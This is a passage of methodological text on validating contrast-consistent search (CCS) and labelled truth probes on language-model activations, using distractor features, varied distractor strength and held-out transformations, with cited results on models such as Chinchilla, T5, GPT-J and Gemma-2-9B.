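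Another check is to add a distractor that the design did not anticipate. The experimenter could end each review with "I saw it on a Monday" or "I saw it on a Friday", keep the same day in all four versions of the review, and train a new probe. If the new probe predicts the day, the method is still finding whichever feature is most prominent.

Gradually strengthening the distractor gives a rough measure of how prominent truth is. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of times Alice's opinion appeared from zero to seven. One mention was enough to mislead the probes on Chinchilla and T5, but not on T5-FLAN-XXL.

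Even a distractor that is the same for every text can make CCS less accurate. When Roger added "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, though a probe trained with labels did not. CCS worked better on activations from eight layers earlier, and its accuracy on UnifiedQA was unaffected. If a probe fails this check, it may therefore be worth trying a different layer before changing the set of transformations.

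Finally, the experimenter should hold out one transformation and test the trained probe on it without refitting. Jayabahu did this with labelled probes on the task where Gemma-2-9B had to infer a secret bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on two of the four templates had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards. This was a fairly mild test because all the templates required the same comparison.

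The held-out transformation should change a rival feature that the training transformations left unchanged. For the film reviews, that feature could be the tone of the plot. The experimenter takes a few hundred reviews that have a separate plot summary, replaces each summary with one from a randomly chosen different film, and keeps the reviewer's verdict. A probe that tracks the verdict should give the same answer after the swap. If many answers change, a probe trained with labels on the swapped reviews can help show whether the model still represents the verdict in them or the mismatch has disrupted that representation.
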